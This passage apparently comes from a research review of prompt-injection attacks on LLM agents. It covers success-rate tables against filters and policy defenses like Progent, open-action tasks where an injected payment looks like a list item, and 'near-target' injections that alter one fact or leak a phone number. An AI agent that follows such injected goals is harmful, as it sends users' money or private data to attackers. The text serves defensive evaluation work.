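| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

An agent with a fully specified task has no good reason to send money to a stranger, but if the user has asked it to complete a to-do list, a payment can look like one more item. The attacker then doesn't need to contradict the user or use the suspicious wording that filters look for.

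Progent and DRIFT don't depend on how an attack is worded. A user's request to follow a list often mentions no action that changes anything, so the initial policy may allow only reading, which blocks a payment however the attacker phrases it. But updating the policy to permit the legitimate items on the list can also permit the attacker's action. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDojo raised the number of successful attacks on Progent's open-action tasks from one to five of 24.

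The 24 pairs come from only four user tasks, all in the Banking and Slack suites. Attacks also tend to be easier in those suites than in Travel, where the attacker's goal often takes several unrelated steps, so part of the difference may come from the suites. However, AgentDyn has 114 open-action pairs and shows the same pattern. AutoDojo's success rate against DataFilter on AgentDyn was 58.8% for open actions, 39.9% for open details and 15.8% for fully specified tasks.

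### Injections close to the user's task

PISmith and AutoDojo change an injection's wording but keep the attacker's goal fixed. An attacker can also choose a goal that is easier to achieve. In an October 2026 study, Gong and colleagues examine goals that differ only slightly from the user's request. Such an attack might change one fact in an announcement or add a private telephone number that the user wanted left out.

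They call these near-target injections. If y is a legitimate answer and d measures how much two answers differ, a near target is an answer a that is incorrect or harmful and satisfies

d(a, y) ≤ ε

for some small limit ε. In practice, a language model proposed the targets and wrote the injections, and the researchers combined automatic checks with human review to confirm that the targets were really wrong or harmful. They didn't count an attack as successful if the model made the same mistake without an injection.

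They tested seven models, with three attempts per task. On text tasks, incorrect near targets raised the success rate by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points compared with fixed goals, and harmful ones raised it by 1.7 to 17.3 points. Both kinds also raised the rate for every model on agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, harmful near targets succeeded on 18.4% of text tasks, about half as often as incorrect ones.

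Every model faced the same texts, so these attacks weren't adaptive in the usual sense. An attacker who refined the wording for a particular model would probably do better. But the model that wrote the injections had seen the user's request and a correct answer, which an outsider often can't see.

Ma and colleagues think the natural way for an attacker to get around defenses that restrict actions is to choose goals that resemble the user's likely intention. For example, if a user asks an agent to add a meeting from an email to the calendar, an injection that changes only the meeting time may need no permission beyond those the task requires. AutoDojo kept its goals fixed, so its low success rates against Progent don't show how well Progent would resist this kind of attack.

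### How much access attackers really need

When a company keeps its model closed and its filter private, outsiders mostly lack the access that Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers. But Meta published the weights of Meta-SecAlign, so anyone can calculate gradients for it and try the resulting attacks on products that use it.

AutoDojo weakens the objection for filters in general, because its attacker got past PIGuard and DataFilter while learning only whether each attempt worked. Ma and colleagues also gave AutoDojo a defense's internal scores and flags, which didn't help much. Keeping those details secret may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can keep testing.

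However, an attacker needs access to an agent to test attacks on it repeatedly. With a public assistant, they can open an account and practice. To attack a company's internal agent, they might have to send each version to a real employee, wait for somebody to use the agent on it, and find out whether it worked. Every failed attempt could alert the company. PISmith also requires access to the user's request, which its attacking model reads before writing the injection.

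A weak attacker's success is strong evidence against a defense, because anyone with more access could do the same, but the attacker's failure is much weaker evidence that the defense works. Both weak and strong attackers have beaten the filters. AutoDojo tested Progent only against a weak attacker, and Ma and colleagues describe their success rates as a lower bound. They didn't test an attacker who can read Progent's policy and choose a goal that the policy already permits.
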